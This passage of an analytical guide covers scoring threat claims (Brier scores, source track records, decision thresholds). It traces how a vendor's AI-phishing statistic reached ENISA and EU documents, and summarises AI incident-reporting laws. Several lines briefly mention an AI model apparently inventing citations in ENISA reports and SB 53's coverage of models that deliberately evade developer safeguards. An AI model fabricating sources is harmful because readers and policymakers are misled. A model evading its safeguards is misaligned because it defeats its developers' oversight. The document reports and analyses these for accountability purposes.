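On the review date, someone other than the original graders should look for corrections, withdrawals and new evidence. They enter the new probability below the old one rather than overwriting it, because the old one is needed for scoring.

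### The Brier score

Once later evidence settles a claim, the office can score the probability it gave. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The outcome counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

| Claim | Probability given | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | True (1) | 0.01 |
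| Second | 70% | True (1) | 0.09 |
| Third | 70% | False (0) | 0.49 |
| Fourth | 20% | False (0) | 0.04 |

The errors add up to 0.63, and dividing by four gives a score of about 0.16. A perfect grader would score 0, and one who wrote 50% every time would score 0.25.

Squaring the errors removes any reward for exaggeration. Suppose a grader correctly believes a claim is 70% likely. Writing 70% gives an average squared error of 0.21. Writing 100% to look decisive gives 0.30, and writing 50% to look cautious gives 0.25.

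In Mandel's paper, a prediction market in which American intelligence analysts traded forecasts on a classified network scored 0.188. The five analysts' own forecasts scored between 0.145 and 0.362, but the analysts did not all answer the same questions, and some questions are easier than others. An office should therefore compare two graders only on claims that both graded. It also needs dozens of settled claims before a difference in scores means much.

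### A record for each source

The same settled claims can be sorted by source and subject. Suppose an office has settled 20 claims by Tallow Security, the invented vendor, about servers and malicious files, and 18 were true. It has also settled four of Tallow's claims that attackers used AI, and two were true. A common way to stop small samples from producing extreme answers is to add one imaginary true claim and one imaginary false one to each count:

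servers and files: 19/22 ≈ 86%

use of AI: 3/6 = 50%

If the office recorded its starting probabilities, it can turn these shares into rough likelihood ratios. Suppose both kinds of claim started at about 50%, or even odds. For servers and files, 86% is odds of about 6 to 1, so the likelihood ratio for Tallow's word is about 6. For the use of AI, the odds haven't moved, so the ratio is 1, and Tallow's word hasn't helped the office judge these claims so far. Four cases are too few to hold that against the company, but a single mark of 20 out of 24 would have hidden the difference between the two kinds of claim.

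### Claims that never settle

Many threat claims remain unresolved because victims keep quiet, logs disappear and nobody catches the attacker. Intelligence agencies have had the same problem even with easier material. When the CIA reviewed its old estimates in the 1950s, it needed a third verdict, "cannot tell", beside right and wrong. Riehle quotes Abbot Smith, a senior CIA analyst who tried to calculate how often the estimates were right and found that "it proved to be impossible". In a 2016 review of the US Office of Naval Intelligence, 45% of judgements were unclear. In one study of Canadian analysts, however, 80% of forecasts were clear enough to score, which suggests that careful wording solves part of the problem.

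A good warning can also prompt action that makes it look false, as may have happened with the PHP flaws. Riehle reports that Martin Herem, who commanded Estonia's defence forces, told his intelligence chief that "failure is written into your job description". If a warning of war leads to a mobilisation that deters the enemy, the warning looks like a mistake. The office should record such a threat claim as unsettled because people acted on it, and leave it out of the score.

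In the meantime, the most useful things to score are smaller predictions that will settle by a known date. A grader who can't find out whether an AI agent robbed the hospital can still put a probability on "another company will find Tallow's server address in its own logs by 1 June" or "Tallow will correct this report within a year". An office can also test its graders on old claims whose answers are known, such as ESET's original announcement of PromptLock without the later correction, provided the graders don't remember the story. It can also check how often two graders trace a claim to the same first source.

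These are imperfect substitutes, because someone who is good at predicting corrections may be poor at judging whether a state was behind an attack, and file hashes will always be easier to settle than motives. The office should therefore publish the number of unsettled claims beside its score. A score of 0.10 looks excellent, but it is weak evidence of skill if it covers only eight claims out of 200.

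### From a grade to a decision

Policymakers may not act on a judgement even when it is accurate. In October 1990 American intelligence correctly predicted that Yugoslavia would break up within a year and that severe ethnic conflict would follow, but the prediction had little effect on policy. Riehle cites several explanations, including that senior officials were busy with the Soviet Union and that two of them considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia. The analysts also concluded that the United States could do little to prevent the break-up, which left policymakers with no decision to make.

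A grade is more useful if it arrives with a list of possible actions and the probability at which each becomes worthwhile. The basic rule is:

act when probability × avoided loss > cost

The avoided loss is the damage that the action would prevent if the claim is true. Dividing the action's cost by the avoided loss gives the threshold, the lowest probability that justifies the action.

Suppose a health ministry reads that criminals have an AI agent that can break into a common type of hospital records system. Its graders estimate a 20% chance that the claim is true, with a range of 10–35%. The ministry could pay for an extra offline copy of each hospital's records, or it could order every hospital to replace the system within a year.

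| | Offline copies | Replacement order |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €2 million | €200 million |
| Loss avoided if the claim is true | €100 million | €400 million |
| 20% of the avoided loss | €20 million | €80 million |
| Threshold | 2% | 50% |
| Decision at 20% | Act | Don't act yet |

The ministry should buy the copies even though it thinks the claim is probably false, and it should hold off on the order. The whole range of 10–35% lies between the two thresholds, so arguing about whether 20% should be 25% would be a waste of time.

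Once the copies are in place, the order would prevent only another €300 million of damage, so its threshold rises to 67%. A conclusive test of the claim could still be worthwhile. If it showed that the claim was true, the order would prevent €300 million of damage at a cost of €200 million, a gain of €100 million. There is a 20% chance of that result, so the ministry could reasonably spend up to €20 million on the test, if the answer would arrive in time to be useful.

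The formula omits some benefits. Offline copies also protect against ordinary ransomware, so their net cost is lower than €2 million and possibly negative. A ministry may also reasonably pay more than the formula allows to avoid deaths or a loss it could not recover from. But graders should not raise the 20% probability just because hospitals are involved, since the avoided loss already includes severity and this would count it twice.

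The avoided loss is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. If a vendor persuaded the ministry that €40 billion was at stake, the replacement order would be justified even if the threat claim had only a 0.5% chance of being true, and few claims can be shown to be less likely than that. A damage estimate is also a claim, and a large one needs its own grading record.

### How a vendor's 82.6% became official

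Governments don't always check the figures they use. In October 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, wrote in the summary of its annual threat survey, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, that AI-supported phishing "reportedly represented more than 80 percent of observed social engineering activity worldwide" (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025).

The footnote to a similar sentence later in the survey cites KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025), which gives 82.6% as the share of phishing emails that "utilized AI" between September 2024 and February 2025. KnowBe4 sells anti-phishing training for staff and the email filter that supplied the data. The main text of the ENISA survey applies the figure to "all phishing emails", and the summary extends it to social engineering worldwide, which also includes fraudulent phone calls and text messages that an email filter doesn't scan.

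The original figure was poorly supported. KnowBe4 doesn't explain what counts as using AI, how it detected AI or how many emails it analysed. Its report also describes randomly generated filler text in a malicious file as "AI-generated obfuscation", but a few lines of ordinary code can produce random text. If the company applied the same loose standard to emails, many of the 82.6% may have involved no AI.

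ENISA then used the claim in a public awareness campaign. European Newsroom, a service run by news agencies, attributed it to ENISA and dropped the word "reportedly". A week or two later, KnowBe4's *Phishing Remains the Top Initial Access Vector in Cyberattacks Across Europe* (2025) quoted the claim as ENISA's, without mentioning that the number had come from KnowBe4. A reader of both KnowBe4 publications could have thought that a government agency had confirmed the company's research.

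ENISA (2025) was careful in some respects. Its published method for such surveys includes a step called "Validate Sources", and anyone can trace the figure because of the footnote. ENISA also cautions in the survey that more reporting of a threat may reflect the audience's interest rather than more attacks.

Its sources did come under scrutiny, but for a different fault. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, clicked on links in two ENISA reports and found that many led nowhere, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong, and the researchers found strong signs that an AI model had invented sources. ENISA later issued a revised version that corrected some of the links, according to CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*. The January 2026 version of the threat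 survey lists two rounds of changes, both described only as "References edited", and still includes the 80% figure. The KnowBe4 report exists and its link was not the problem, so a search for invented sources would not have flagged it.

Weak numbers also reach lawmakers directly. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies a proposed new Cybersecurity Act, opens with a projection that ransomware will strike every two seconds by 2031, compared with every 11 seconds "today". The projection isn't about AI, but it has the same defects. The figures come from a 2023 publication, "Who's Who in Ransomware", so "today" was at least two years old. One strike every 11 seconds would be about 2.9 million a year, whereas ransomware gangs named roughly 8,000 victims in 2025. The larger number may include failed attempts, but the passage doesn't define a strike. Most of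 the Commission's case concerns other matters, such as slow certification, and doesn't depend on the projection, so the report could easily have left it out.

### What publishers should disclose

ENISA could not have graded KnowBe4's figure properly even if it had tried, because the necessary facts were missing. Five pieces of information would have been enough to grade it.

| Item | What to publish | What KnowBe4's report contains |
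|---|---|---|
| Definition | The least that counts as AI use | "Some use of AI" |
| Denominator | How many cases, from where, and what was left out | Emails seen by its own filter, with no total |
| Method | How analysts recognised AI, and how often they would be wrong | Nothing |
| Interests | Products or funding that the finding could help | Open promotion of its filter |
| Corrections | The old figure, the new one, the date and the reason | No list of corrections |

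The company can report its figures more clearly, as it does for a less prominent finding about fake job applications, where it gives the total, 512 emails, and breaks it down by the kind of job and mailbox. But it prints "53.5% YoY increase!" beside the 82.6% without saying whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. The share a year earlier was 54% if the increase is relative, or 29% if it is in percentage points.

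Publishers have three main objections. The first is cost. This objection is weak for most items on the list, since a company that has calculated a percentage already knows the total. Measuring errors takes more effort, but KnowBe4 could run its method on a thousand phishing emails from 2019, before chatbots were in common use, and count the false alarms.

A better objection is that a vendor who explains exactly how it recognises AI-written emails also reveals how to avoid detection. The vendor can still publish its error rates without the method, or show the method to outside reviewers in confidence.

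Legal risk is the hardest objection to answer. A victim's lawyers may quote a correction as an admission, and a company that names a culprit may face a defamation suit. If disclosure becomes too dangerous, companies will publish less, and some true warnings will be lost. It therefore seems wiser to expect the five items with figures than with warnings. A company that can't support a percentage could omit it and describe the attacks it saw. In an emergency, it could publish the warning at once and the details a month later. A missing item should lower the grade without preventing publication.

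A single reader can't make a vendor disclose anything, but an agency like ENISA has some leverage, because vendors like to be cited. It could announce that it will not quote a statistic unless the vendor discloses the five items. It would then have to give up some convenient sources. The first two footnotes in ENISA (2026), a paper on cybersecurity and frontier AI, link to company blogs. One of these is about the mean time to exploit a flaw turning negative, which a few extreme cases can cause.

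### Reports and audits required by law

When disclosure is voluntary, companies will always favour the incidents they want to discuss. Several new laws require AI developers to report other incidents, though mostly to officials rather than the public.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the incidents the law covers: model tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that results in harm, loss of control that leads to injury or major property damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Ordinary misuse, such as phishing, isn't on the list. A spying campaign like GTG-1002 might not be covered either if it only stole data.

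The reports can be very short. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. None of these items would let an official check the developer's account against its logs.

The public will see even less, because the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* exempts the reports from the state's public records law. State officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report of anonymised, combined information, which could show whether incidents are becoming more common but won't help anyone grade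 a claim about a particular incident.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, according to the law firm ZwillGen. This provision may matter more to graders, because a developer that risks a penalty for a false statement is less likely to make one, which raises the likelihood ratio of its statements. The effect could be small, since a lawyer can usually find wording that is vague and true.

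New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The deadline is 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An account written after three days will contain more mistakes than one written after 15, though the company will have had less time to polish it. Officials should grade it as provisional and set an early review date. The reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which will summarise its regulatory work each year, the New York Law Journal (2025) reports. The department can accept compliance with federal rules instead, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, so what the reports contain could change.

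The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Officials have to protect confidential information in these reports, so outsiders probably won't be able to read them. The Act also requires developers to evaluate advanced models before release, and the European Commission (2026) plans to be able to run its own evaluations, including for cybersecurity, in 2027. Officials could then test a lab's claims about what its model can do.

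*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can ask for documents that a developer would not have volunteered, so an audit could be much stronger evidence than an incident report the developer writes itself. But an audit of safety practices may not check the percentages in a lab's threat reports, and it's too early to know how much detail outsiders will get.

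The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against vendors as well as labs. It enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices and expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims in their advertising. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was 53% accurate on general-purpose content in independent testing. A vendor that uses an unsupported figure about AI attacks to sell a product could face a similar case. The FTC would have to show that the figure was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. This is harder to show for a claim about criminals in general than for a claim about the product.

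FTC complaints and settlements are public, but most of what the agency collects during an investigation is not, so officials will often have evidence that other graders can't see. An official who has read a confidential incident report can still tell other graders whether it supports the developer's published account and whether anyone outside the company has checked it.
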